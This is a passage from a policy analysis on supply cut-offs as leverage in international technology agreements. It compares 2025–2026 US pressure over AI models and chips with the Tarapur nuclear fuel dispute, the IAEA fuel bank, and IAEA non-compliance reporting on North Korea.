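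The sanctions slowed the prosecutor's office but did not stop its investigations, according to Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar who studies the court's use of technology. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German public company. Leaving American suppliers altogether will take longer, because the prosecutor's office also stores and analyses its evidence on American cloud software.

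In September 2026, the Russian news report *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (Vedomosti, 2026) stated that Microsoft had stopped working with the court because of US restrictions. If that is correct, Smith's assurance from 2025 no longer holds, and the court may have less time than it hoped. A month later, in an answer published as UK Parliament's *International Criminal Court* (2026), the British government said that it "strongly disagrees" with the sanctions and was still considering how to support the people affected.

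The episode matters for an independent verifier because inspectors of an AI agreement would need email, cloud storage and bank accounts, and a provider state may control the companies that supply them. That state could then put pressure on the people who judge compliance as well as on the recipient. Interviewed by Anderson (2026) in *US sanctions*, Thorne suggests that the US administration may see the court as "an institutional pilot", which would make other international bodies possible targets.

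### Digital taxes and China's AI framework

Trump made the third threat himself, in public. Several countries tax large online companies on what they earn from local users, and most of the companies that pay are American. On 25 August 2025 he told every country with such taxes or similar regulations that, unless it removed them, he would raise tariffs and "institute Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*. Butler (2025) reported that he complained the rules discriminated against American companies and gave Chinese companies a complete pass.

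A European Commission spokeswoman replied the next day that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its territory, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025). Trump had not named a country or set a deadline, so it is hard to tell how seriously he meant the threat about chips. But he linked chips to a tax dispute without mentioning any security risk. If his government later restricted chips to a country with a digital tax and cited smuggling, that country would have good reason to suspect a pretext.

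The fourth episode concerns Pax Silica, a nonbinding pact that the United States launched in 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined. The pact gives members access to shared investments in AI projects and encourages them to coordinate export controls. In June 2026, 35 countries signed an even looser agreement, the AI Opportunity Statement, which is a symbolic declaration of common purpose with the United States.

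In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning those 35 countries that they cannot belong to both the American and the Chinese AI camps. Its central line is "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*). Kazakhstan prompted the letter by joining Pax Silica in June and then China's framework as well. The penalty would be exclusion from the American group and its investments (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*).

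Nobody had carried out this threat by mid-August. The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish when or in what form the government would send it, and the State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". An American official defended the reasoning, saying that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while signing up to China's competing vision.

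Countries that pool technology and coordinate export controls do have a reason to care about each other's ties to a rival, and an AI alliance is much closer to the subject of Pax Silica than minerals are to satellite internet. The timing is more troubling, because the countries signed first and would learn of the condition later. They could then lose a benefit over a diplomatic choice without having misused any technology. An AI agreement that let the provider add conditions after signing would be open to the same objection, even if each new condition related to AI.

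### How allies reacted to the June cut-off

The June 2026 order contained no demands on foreign governments, but allies still took it as proof of what Washington could do. Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in France three days later. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way there that the episode showed the need to "build out and diversify". Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said it showed how vulnerable Europe and Canada would be if they lost access to advanced models.

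At the opening dinner, delegates asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other Americans about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. One diplomat said these could be countries or companies (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). Broader access would help G7 countries build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The EU already wanted to study Mythos, which no European bank had been able to use.

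The summit ended with a promise to cooperate more closely on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europe and the United States shared an interest in letting people and companies use the best models safely. Over lunch, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI. Canada supported them, but the meeting produced nothing binding, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

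The trusted-partner scheme would have given allies access, but the United States would still have chosen the partners. Nothing in the reports suggests that a partner could have appealed against its removal. If the partners were companies, the United States could also have kept supplying a country's banks while refusing its government.

Some European politicians drew a harsher conclusion. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States had a real "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was more than willing to use it. Aura Salla, from the parliament's largest group, said Europe could not keep building on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government".

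The EU nevertheless joined Pax Silica in late June. France dropped its objection after informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American export controls on chips, for instance on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, also asked for guarantees of future access to American chips and models. This was his main request, but he did not receive even an informal promise, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*.

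The EU failed even with a huge market and ASML's machines to bargain with, so a smaller recipient is unlikely to do better alone. Unless the United States makes a binding promise of access elsewhere, its supply remains voluntary, and the EU would have little legal ground for complaint if it lost American models over a trade dispute.

### Washington's answer and the cost of a cut-off

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio responded to the criticism in a cable to American diplomats on 16 July. He wrote that there was no government "magic button" and that neither pausing narrow uses of a powerful technology nor testing it for 30 days before release amounted to a kill switch. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* carries Reuters' account of the cable, which did not mention Anthropic or the June order.

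Rubio's cable was right that officials cannot switch off a model unless a company obeys. But in June Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, and the order was not a narrow pause, since it barred foreigners from every use of its two models. The cable also told diplomats to oppose other countries' "digital sovereignty" measures, including local rules on content moderation. Trump had threatened to restrict chips over similar regulation a year earlier, so the cable was unlikely to calm governments that feared a link between AI access and digital regulation.

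Nick Reiners makes a better case that the fear is overblown. He thinks the June order was a hasty response to a reported jailbreak, and that export controls were the only tool available. If the White House wanted to coerce allies, he argues, it could do so without ordering some of its most profitable companies to turn away customers. He points out that in 2025 the administration relaxed controls on sales of Nvidia's chips to China because it feared that tight limits would hand the market to the Chinese company Huawei. Milward similarly argued to the British parliament that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long, and that technology is one of America's greatest exports.

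The June order did have such a downside. A year earlier, Trump had created a programme to sell allies complete packages of American AI equipment and models. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to his administration, said the sudden cut-off showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme. Joseph Hoefer, of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy, thought the order might be a one-off, but said companies would now have to plan for losing part of their AI systems. The White House said it was balancing innovation with national security.

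These costs did not prevent the order, although they may help explain why Lutnick lifted it so soon. One reason they did not prevent it is that the company loses the sales, while the official who signs the letter may care more about a security scare or a negotiation. Cutting off a single customer, such as one prosecutor, costs even the company very little.

Reiners's argument also applies better to cut-offs than to threats, because a provider whose threat succeeds never has to cut anyone off. Let G be the value to the provider of the concession it wants and q the chance that the recipient gives in. If the recipient refuses, the provider carries out the threat with probability e, at a cost to itself of C. Let D be the business it loses in the long run because customers hear of the threat and look elsewhere. Making the threat pays when:

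q × G > (1 − q) × e × C + D

A threat to cut off access can be worth making even when carrying it out would be foolish. In the earlier illustration, which used invented figures, leverage was worth 10 to the provider and a cut-off cost it 20 in lost sales. If half of all recipients give in and the provider acts on only a quarter of the threats that fail, the expected gain is 5 and the expected cost of cut-offs is 2.5. The threat is therefore still worth making if D is below 2.5.

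A recipient may also give in even if it thinks a cut-off is unlikely. If conceding would mean a loss of 20 and losing access a loss of 100, the recipient does better to concede whenever it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 20%. A second supplier that reduced the loss of access to 50 would raise that threshold to 40%. Recipients can therefore protect themselves by finding alternatives, and their search also raises D, the provider's long-run loss from making threats.

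### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

It is hard to measure how often providers make such threats, but the four episodes are few compared with the number of disputes the United States has had with its partners since 2025. At the hearing with Milward, a member of parliament recalled that in January 2026 Trump had threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs to obtain Greenland. The committee's chair called tariffs the White House's "weapon of choice" and could only speculate that cloud services might be next. This supports Reiners's view that Washington has other tools it would rather use.

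But a published list of threats may omit one that worked in a private meeting, or include one that unnamed sources described but nobody made. China has used the tactic too. Stanciuc notes that it used its near-monopolies in critical minerals to retaliate during the tariff war, so a recipient that switched from an American provider to a Chinese one would not necessarily be safer.

None of these cases clearly shows a government giving way because of a technology threat alone. Ukraine made a deal, but may have had other reasons. The court's investigations continued, and the EU responded to the threat over digital taxes by defending its right to regulate. If more such cases came to light, Reiners's position would be much weaker. Recipients could reasonably worry less if governments repeatedly refused and kept their access.

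Recipients' efforts to protect themselves are easier to observe, although they began before the June order. The European Commission's package of measures to build up European technology and Canada's plan for an alternative to the big AI companies both came out in the first days of June, before the cut-off. France had already begun moving civil servants from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a French system. By October, according to Reiners, the EU and Canada were looking to work together to strengthen their bargaining position.

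Three in four European businesses fear an American kill switch as much as a ransomware attack, according to TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch*. But replacing a supplier is expensive. Adshead (2026), in *Kill switch and catch-up*, describes a "$2tn revenue chasm" that European industrial policy would have to bridge. In November, The Irish Times' *Is the European Union getting real about ending tech dependence?* (2026) judged that Brussels was moving in the right direction but could push national governments further.

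A government could end its dependence on a provider more quickly by using a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Reiners considers these models comparable to American ones in performance and much cheaper to run. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, so it would protect the government from blackmail, but the government would also have less to lose if it broke its limits under an AI agreement. The more providers use access as pressure in other disputes, the more recipients will prepare to do without it, which will make justified withdrawals less effective.

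## Nuclear fuel supply, from the Tarapur cut-off to an international fuel bank

In 1963 the United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium its Tarapur nuclear power station would need for 30 years, and India agreed to run the reactors on nothing else. India therefore could not protect the station by finding a second supplier. In 1978 the US Congress attached a new condition to nuclear exports. India refused to meet it, and the last American shipment arrived around the end of 1980.

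Unlike the foreign users who lost Anthropic's models in 2026, India had a promise of supply in a signed agreement. When cooperation resumed in 2008, India asked for much stronger protection. By then the IAEA was also considering a fuel reserve for states whose suppliers had failed them. IAEA members would settle the conditions of access in advance.

### What the two sides promised in 1963

The American company General Electric supplied Tarapur's two reactors. The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) reproduces the terms of the deal. Under Article VII, India guaranteed that it would not use American material or equipment for atomic weapons, research on them or any other military purpose. If India broke its guarantees and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time, Article VI allowed the United States to suspend or end the agreement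 and demand its equipment and fuel back.

In 1971 the United States and India handed the inspections to the IAEA. Its Board of Governors, a treaty body, could now determine that either country had violated the safeguards, but the United States kept control of the fuel.

Two weak points in the 1963 text later caused trouble. The text recorded India's position that it accepted checks on the equipment only because the station would run on American fuel, but the same sentence recorded that the United States disagreed. The text also banned "atomic weapons" without mentioning nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as excavation. In a telegram, the State Department (1970) held that India would violate the terms of supply if it used plutonium from American-assisted reactors even for "peaceful" explosives.

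India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium did not come from Tarapur, where India had not chemically separated the plutonium from the spent fuel. That year, India explicitly promised that Tarapur's fuel would be used only in the power station.

### A new condition for an old contract

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act became law on 10 March 1978. After a grace period, it allowed exports of nuclear fuel to a state not recognised as a nuclear power only if that state had placed all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, a requirement known as full-scope safeguards. India let inspectors into Tarapur and other plants that held foreign material, but not into those it had developed itself. It would open these only when every other country, including the nuclear powers, did the same.

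The Act divided the decision on each export among three American institutions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent five-member agency, checked the licence application against fixed criteria. If the NRC could not approve the export, the President could still authorise it on the ground that refusal would seriously damage non-proliferation aims or endanger national security. Congress then had 60 days to overturn the President's decision, but both the House and the Senate had to vote to do so, which favoured India.

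The commissioners split two to two over the first Indian application in April 1978, and President Carter approved it a week later. He argued that a refusal would undermine efforts to persuade India to accept full-scope safeguards (American Presidency Project, *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*). In July the House voted 227 to 181 against blocking the shipment (Voteview, *95th Congress > House > Vote 1172*).

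The next dispute, over about 40 tonnes of fuel, began with an argument about whether the new condition applied. It covered any application filed after 10 September 1979, and any earlier one if the first export "would occur" on or after 10 March 1980. India's agent had filed two applications before the first deadline, in September 1978 and August 1979. But the NRC had asked the State Department questions that it did not answer until 7 May 1980, after the second deadline. On 16 May the commissioners unanimously found they could not approve the licences.

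The State Department maintained that the applicant's planned shipping date determined whether the new condition applied. The NRC's general counsel called this position "not defensible" in a memorandum printed with the U.S. Senate hearings of June 1980. He pointed out that it would exempt a 1975 South African application for highly enriched uranium even if the government approved it five years later. A State Department official had also told Congress in 1978 that recipients would have to accept full-scope safeguards within two years.

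The State Department and the NRC differed less about what India had done than about its assurances for the future, which the NRC found insufficient. Nosenzo, in *Export License Application Analysis*, told the NRC on the State Department's behalf that India had adhered to the 1963 agreement. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher told the senators that, as far as the government knew, this was true.

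India had warned that if deliveries stopped, it would consider itself free of its own promises, including one not to reprocess the 200 tonnes of fuel it already had. Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, wrote that India was holding this fuel "hostage". The fuel contained more than a tonne of plutonium, which India had not ruled out using for explosives. Past deliveries had therefore given the recipient some leverage over the provider.

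Gilinsky saw the warning as a reason to refuse the shipments, because a promise that lapses with the next late shipment is worth little. President Carter saw it as a reason to approve them, arguing in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980) that they would keep American controls on the fuel already supplied and give India no grounds to claim that the United States had broken the agreement.

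### Foreign policy on both sides of the vote

Carter also had diplomatic reasons. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan six months earlier, and he wanted closer ties with a large democracy in the region. Christopher told the senators that India had begun to oppose the invasion and that its prime minister, Indira Gandhi, had spoken out against critics of the failed American rescue mission in Iran. He also feared that the Soviets would replace the United States as Tarapur's supplier. Gilinsky noted that India had enough fuel to last until the beginning of 1983, so the station did not urgently need the shipments.

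Brzezinski's early 1980 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* states the diplomatic motive more openly. He reported that most agencies wanted to issue both licences because a gesture to India should be "gracious". The Department of Energy thought Congress might be easier to win over if the government issued one licence at a time and kept India "on a short leash".

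Unrelated interests also influenced the opponents. Several conservatives in Congress objected to the sale because of India's military ties with the Soviet Union. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, supporters complained that opponents were merely punishing India for those ties.

In September 1980 the House voted 298 to 98 to block the fuel export to India. Carter telephoned several wavering senators, and the Senate then voted 48 to 46 to allow it. If the export had required approval from both chambers, the House vote would have blocked it.

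The provider's outside interests in this case favoured the recipient. If India's refusal of full-scope safeguards justified a cut-off, Carter was too slow to stop supplying fuel, like the provider in the earlier illustration that does not want to lose a good customer. The fixed criteria did not prevent this because the President could set them aside, but they did require him to give his reasons in public. The US Commerce Secretary did not do so when he restricted Anthropic's models in 2026.

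### Who broke the agreement

After Carter's victory, India received only one of the two shipments. By April 1981 the new Reagan administration had told India that it would end the agreement unilaterally, according to NZPA's *U.S. 'has cut Indian N-link'*, citing the Indian newspaper *The Hindu*.

India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, explained his government's view to parliament in the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). He argued that a law passed in 1978 could not affect an agreement made in 1963, so the United States owed India fuel until 1993. American officials had replied that they could not supply it and that Congress would not agree to an exception.

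On the terms of the contract, India had the better case. General treaty law does not normally let a state use its own legislation to excuse a failure to perform. The 1963 agreement made equipment exports subject to each country's laws and licence requirements, but its article on fuel contained no such condition. The American government had also told Congress that India was meeting its obligations.

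The American case is stronger when judged by the purpose of the deal. The United States had offered fuel to encourage peaceful uses of nuclear energy, but in 1974 India showed that it could make a nuclear explosive, and in 1980 India still would not rule out further "peaceful" tests. A provider could reasonably hesitate to keep supplying such a programme, even if the Tarapur fuel itself was not diverted.

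No court or arbitrator ruled on the question. To use the 1963 termination clause, the United States would have had to accuse India of violating its guarantees. Congress instead changed the conditions for everyone, and the supply ended without a finding against India. A recipient of AI benefits could lose them in the same way if the provider's legislature passed a new export law, even if the agreement carefully regulated findings of breach.

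The two governments reached a compromise when Gandhi visited Washington in July 1982, a visit covered in the Christian Science Monitor's *US, India mend diplomatic fences; Mrs. Gandhi seeks to change pro-Soviet image*. France would supply the fuel instead of the United States, and the 1963 agreement would otherwise remain intact. This kept the safeguards in force without a vote in Congress. Rao told parliament that India wanted to keep parts of the agreement and that he did not want to face the consequences of ending it unilaterally. Piloo Mody, an opposition member, called it "somewhat childish" to insist on an agreement that the Americans had made clear they would not carry out.

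By October the French had accepted that India could reprocess the fuel, but they wanted safeguards to continue after 1993. Rao refused because India had already rejected the same demand from the United States. France took over the supply but ended deliveries in 1993, when the original 30 years ran out. According to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993), some Indian nuclear officials suspected a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

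### The protections India obtained in 2008

Under the 1978 rules, the United States could not resume supplying nuclear fuel to India. In 2006 Congress passed a law that let the President exempt an agreement with India from several requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. On 10 October 2008 the two countries signed a new nuclear pact, the *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America*.

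Article 5.6 deals with the loss of a supplier. The United States promised to help India get fuel from companies in several countries and to support an Indian reserve large enough to guard against interruptions over the reactors' lifetime. It also agreed to join India in seeking a separate supply agreement with the IAEA. If deliveries still failed, the two governments would convene a group of friendly suppliers, including Russia, France and the United Kingdom, to restore them. In return, India accepted permanent safeguards on its civilian plants, although it could take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped.

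Other articles slow down a withdrawal and require the provider to explain it:

| Article | What a government must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Give reasons, on request, for a slow export licence | When it expects to need more than two months |
| 4.2 | Hold urgent consultations, on request, about a refused or late licence | Within 30 days; a licence counts as late after four months |
| 13.2 | Consult the other side about any non-compliance | "Promptly" |
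| 14.1 | Give written notice, with reasons, before ending the agreement | One year |
| 14.6 | Pay market value and removal costs before taking back fuel or equipment | Before removal |
| 16.2 | Give notice that it will not renew the agreement | Six months before the end of the first 40 years or of any later ten-year period |

Several of these terms address complaints from the Tarapur dispute. The NRC took almost 20 months to reject the September 1978 application, and the grace period ran out before it decided. Had Article 4.2 applied then, India could have demanded reasons after two months and a meeting soon after four months. Article 16.3 keeps safeguards in force even if the agreement ends, so India could not easily claim again that a halt in supplies had freed it from inspection.

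Article 14.3 requires any violation a government alleges to be a material breach in the sense of the Vienna Convention. If the government cites a breach of IAEA safeguards, "a crucial factor" will be whether the Board of Governors has found non-compliance. A provider would therefore find it awkward to end the agreement solely on its own suspicion. Article 14.2 obliges both sides to consider whether a changed security environment or similar actions by other states prompted the disputed conduct. India could use this to defend a new nuclear test if a rival had tested first.

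The provider still makes the final decision. After consultations, a government that has given notice may stop cooperating as soon as it determines that no acceptable solution is possible, so the one-year notice period does not guarantee fuel for that year. Disputes go to negotiation, not to a court or arbitrator. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, objects that the United States kept the right to suspend fuel supplies or all civil nuclear cooperation unilaterally, as it had done with Tarapur. The United States does have that legal power, but using it would now be more expensive and more public. In the earlier formula for threats, the agreement raises C, the provider's cost of carrying out a threat.

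### A fuel reserve with conditions fixed in advance

India relied on a stronger contract and a promise of several suppliers. The IAEA's fuel bank instead protects states by holding a stock of uranium that their supplier does not control. According to the International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament* (2010), proposals to put nuclear fuel under international management date from the 1950s, but most of those made after 2003 had the narrower aim of guaranteeing fuel to a state whose supplier had cut it off for reasons other than proliferation.

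Russia offered the first reserve. The IAEA Board approved the plan in November 2009 and authorized the agency's Director General in advance to conclude the necessary agreements, according to Harvey's *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*. Russia stored 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel for power reactors, at Angarsk in Siberia. A state in dispute with Russia might still worry about a reserve on Russian soil.

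The IAEA's own bank began with a $50 million pledge from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the investor Warren Buffett. The Board approved it on 3 December 2010, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010) reported. Donations eventually reached about $150 million. Kazakhstan agreed to host the uranium at its Ulba metallurgical plant, and Russia agreed to let it cross Russian territory, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*.

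Stocking the fuel bank took much longer than the vote. In September 2019 the agency was still expecting its first delivery (Dalton, 2019, *First LEU Delivery Expected Within Several Weeks, Says IAEA*). Two deliveries that October and December brought the stock to about 90 tonnes.

Many developing states had distrusted such schemes, fearing that supplier countries would use guaranteed fuel to persuade them to give up enriching uranium themselves, which would make them more dependent. The fear was understandable, since advocates did present the bank as an alternative to national enrichment. According to an IAEA presentation on the bank, member states keep their right to develop their own fuel production. After the vote, the American ambassador to the agency likewise called the bank a step to protect all states' rights to peaceful nuclear energy, according to Kyodo News' *IAEA agrees on establishment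 of int'l nuclear fuel bank* (2010).

A state that wants fuel from the bank must meet five conditions, which the IAEA lists:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to a nuclear power plant;
- the state cannot obtain fuel from the market, from another state or by any other means;
- the agency's latest annual safeguards report found no diversion of declared nuclear material in that state;
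- the Board is not considering any safeguards issue concerning that state;
- the state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, and the agency will apply it to the fuel from the bank.

The Board approved these criteria once, for all states. When a request arrives, the Director General decides whether it meets them and keeps the Board informed, but the members do not vote. A supplier with a seat on the Board therefore cannot block fuel for a state it has just cut off. Board members agreed to the criteria before they knew which states would need the fuel, so they had less reason to favor friends or exclude rivals.

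India would not qualify for the fuel bank, because the final criteria require full-scope safeguards and India's cover only its civilian plants. A 2009 draft would have admitted India, because it opened the bank to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty as long as the supplied fuel was under safeguards. Goldschmidt (2009) objected to this in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, and the final criteria are closer to his position. Under those criteria, the bank would not have helped in the dispute over Tarapur.

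### Two requests to the bank

Suppose a country with one large reactor quarrels with its fuel supplier's government over steel tariffs, and that government refuses the next export licence. The country has accepted full IAEA safeguards, and the inspectors have no open questions about it.

The country first has to look for fuel elsewhere. Other enrichment companies may sell it some, in which case the quarrel causes delay and costs the country money, but the bank is not used. If they all refuse or have none to spare, the country writes to the Director General. He has to decide whether the refused licence is an exceptional circumstance and whether the country has exhausted its alternatives. The three safeguards conditions are easier to judge, because he can read the annual report, check the Board's business and confirm that the agreement is in force.

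If he is satisfied, he informs the Board and signs a supply agreement. The country pays the full cost of restocking the bank. The bank stores the uranium as a chemical compound, so the country also has to find a company to turn it into fuel assemblies that fit its reactor. If only the original supplier can make them, that supplier's government may still be able to keep the reactor idle.

Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's safeguards department, doubted that the Director General could judge the cause of a disruption. The agency does not know the terms of commercial contracts, which usually leave such disputes to three arbitrators, who may take months or years. His doubt matters less when a government has openly refused a licence over tariffs than when the supplier claims that the customer has not paid. The 2009 draft excluded disruptions for technical or commercial reasons, but the published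 criteria refer only to exceptional circumstances, so the Director General has to decide which disruptions qualify.

Suppose the same supplier cuts off a second country over the same tariffs, but inspectors have found traces of uranium at an undeclared site there, and the Board is discussing the finding. The second country has lost its fuel for an equally bad reason and may have searched just as hard for a replacement. It may also meet the condition on diversion because, as Goldschmidt pointed out, an annual report can find no diversion of declared material while questions about undeclared material remain.

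The Director General has to refuse the request under the fourth condition because the Board has an open safeguards issue, even though it has not found the country in violation. He does not weigh how serious the traces are or how badly the country needs electricity. The country can become eligible again by resolving the issue, without a vote on its fuel.

Pre-agreed criteria therefore move the political contest earlier. A hostile government cannot vote against the request, but it can try to get a safeguards issue before the Board and keep it there. Under an AI agreement with a similar rule, a rival could likewise lodge a complaint about a data centre just as the recipient needed help. The agreement could limit the damage by setting a deadline after which an unproven complaint would no longer affect eligibility.

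No state is publicly known to have drawn on the bank, so nobody has yet tested its criteria in a hard case. The lack of use may mean that the market for nuclear fuel works well, or that suppliers see little point in a cut-off that the bank could undo.

### Reserves of computing power and model access

The fuel bank's approach to setting rules would transfer to AI fairly easily. Members of an AI agreement could approve conditions for backup supply in advance and let an official apply them. They could do the same for ordinary supply, with access continuing as long as the latest inspection report showed no forbidden training run. But the fuel bank can use such simple conditions because the IAEA already inspects nuclear material and reports on it every year. An AI agreement would first need inspectors who could produce a comparable report on computing power.

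The stockpile is harder to copy for AI. Unused uranium can be kept for later years, but unused computing time is lost, and newer chips soon outclass stored ones. As a hypothetical example, a reserve of chips that costs $300 million and has to be replaced every five years would cost $60 million a year before electricity and staff, even if no recipient ever asked for help. Members could recover some of this by renting the chips to customers who agreed to give them up at short notice.

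Access to a model is a continuing service that somebody has to run and update. An international body could hold a copy of the weights for emergencies, but it could not safely hand them to a recipient, because the recipient would then have them permanently. The body would have to run the model itself and answer the recipient's requests. The company would also have to deposit each new version, or the backup would become outdated.

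The promise of other suppliers in Article 5.6 may be a better pattern for AI than the fuel bank. The IAEA presentation describes a similar stage before the physical reserve, in which the remaining enrichment companies cover a failed contract in equal shares, with commitments from their governments. Cloud companies in several countries could agree to take over a recipient's essential services. The handover would be easier if hospitals and ministries had already tested their software on a second model, since AI models are less interchangeable than uranium from different enrichers.

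Such an arrangement would have to start much faster than the fuel bank. In mid-1980 Tarapur had enough fuel for about two and a half years, which gave India time to look for another supplier and negotiate with France. Users of Fable 5 lost access within hours. A backup for AI would have to start automatically when the normal supply stopped, and an official would check afterwards whether the recipient qualified.

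It would also need suppliers that the government ordering the cut-off could not control. France could replace the United States at Tarapur because, according to Rao, it was not bound by a domestic law like the American one. A second American cloud company would not help against an American export order, and a foreign company that relied on American chips or models might also need Washington's permission.

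## Inspectors who report to the Security Council: North Korea, Iran and Syria

A state can lose its claim on the fuel bank while the IAEA's Board is still discussing its conduct. A formal judgement of non-compliance takes longer. Inspectors establish the facts, the 35 governments on the Board vote on whether those facts amount to non-compliance, and the UN Security Council can then impose sanctions. Since 1993 the Board has reported North Korea twice, Iran twice and Syria once over disputed nuclear programmes. The Council has imposed sanctions within a year of only one of these reports, the 2006 report on Iran.

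### From an inspector's report to a vote

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out the order of events:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who has to pass the report to the Board.
2. The Board calls on the state to correct any non-compliance that it finds.
3. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members of the agency, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
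4. If the state does not fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may curtail or suspend assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment.

Each Board member has one vote, and a simple majority of those present and voting can make a finding. Some seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the rest. The main suppliers therefore almost always have a seat, but none can block a decision alone.

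The agency's staff may not take instructions from any outside source, and member states promise not to try to influence them. But the Director General works under the Board's control, so the inspectors are independent of individual governments but not of the Board as a whole. Under the Statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance, but there is no deadline, so the Board also controls when to report.

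### The power to stop assistance

The fourth step in Article XII.C lets the IAEA's Board withdraw nuclear benefits without asking the Security Council. These include assistance provided "by the Agency or by a member", so on paper a majority of the Board could tell a provider state to stop supplying a project. Writers on AI governance often describe the IAEA as an inspectorate that can only report what it finds. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, says that the agency cannot take action directly and simply gives information to the Security Council and member states. That is true of trade bans and asset freezes, but not of nuclear benefits.

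The article covers projects that the agency supports and other arrangements where the parties have asked the agency to apply safeguards. It is uncertain how far the article applies to ordinary sales between two countries, and in the best-known cases the Board cut only the agency's own help. In June 1994, the Board suspended all non-medical assistance to North Korea, which was obstructing inspections. North Korea left the agency three days later.

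Iran lost assistance in two stages. In November 2006 the Board declined to support safety work on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for weapons. The following month the Security Council ordered the agency to limit its help to humanitarian and safety purposes and to light-water reactors, the ordinary type used in power stations. On 8 March 2007 the Board agreed by consensus to halt 22 of the agency's 55 projects involving Iran, in whole or in part. This second, larger cut carried out the Council's order, so it is weak evidence of what the Board would do on its own.

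Neither country changed course. The agency mostly supplies training, equipment and expert advice, which a government determined to enrich uranium can do without. An AI body could have more leverage if recipients obtained their cloud computing or model access through it.

Using the earlier invented figures, suppose the Board finds nine out of ten real violations and the Council then acts on a third of those, as it would if each of five members were 20% likely to use a veto. Together they would penalise about 30% of real violations. If a missed violation counts as a loss of 70, the expected loss from a real violation is about 49. A Board that could stop the benefit itself would reduce that to 7, provided its cut-off hurt the violator as much as the Council's. It would also make any wrongful finding much more damaging, because no second body would have to approve the penalty.

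### North Korea and the limits of a large majority

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. Within months, inspectors' samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and in February 1993 Director General Hans Blix showed the Board American satellite photographs of them. The United States had agreed to share the photographs with a Board that included China.

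North Korea refused the inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April 1993 the Board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to report North Korea to the Security Council. The Council asked it to reconsider leaving but imposed no penalty.

A deal with the United States in October 1994 achieved more for a time. North Korea froze its plutonium production, and in return an international consortium was to build it two power reactors and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The oil was much like the benefits an AI agreement might offer, since North Korea received it in instalments in exchange for accepting limits.

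In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which North Korea denied. The consortium's board, representing the United States, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, suspended oil shipments the next month, although no inspector had confirmed the accusation. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of December and announced its exit from the treaty in January 2003. Later evidence supported the enrichment accusation, so the providers may well have been right about the breach. But once they had stopped the oil, they had little left to offer North Korea for keeping the plutonium freeze.

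The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again on 12 February 2003, by 31 votes to none with 2 abstentions. Despite this near-unanimous vote, the Council could not agree even on a statement when it discussed the matter in April, because China, a permanent member, was opposed. The Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test and more than three and a half years after the second report.

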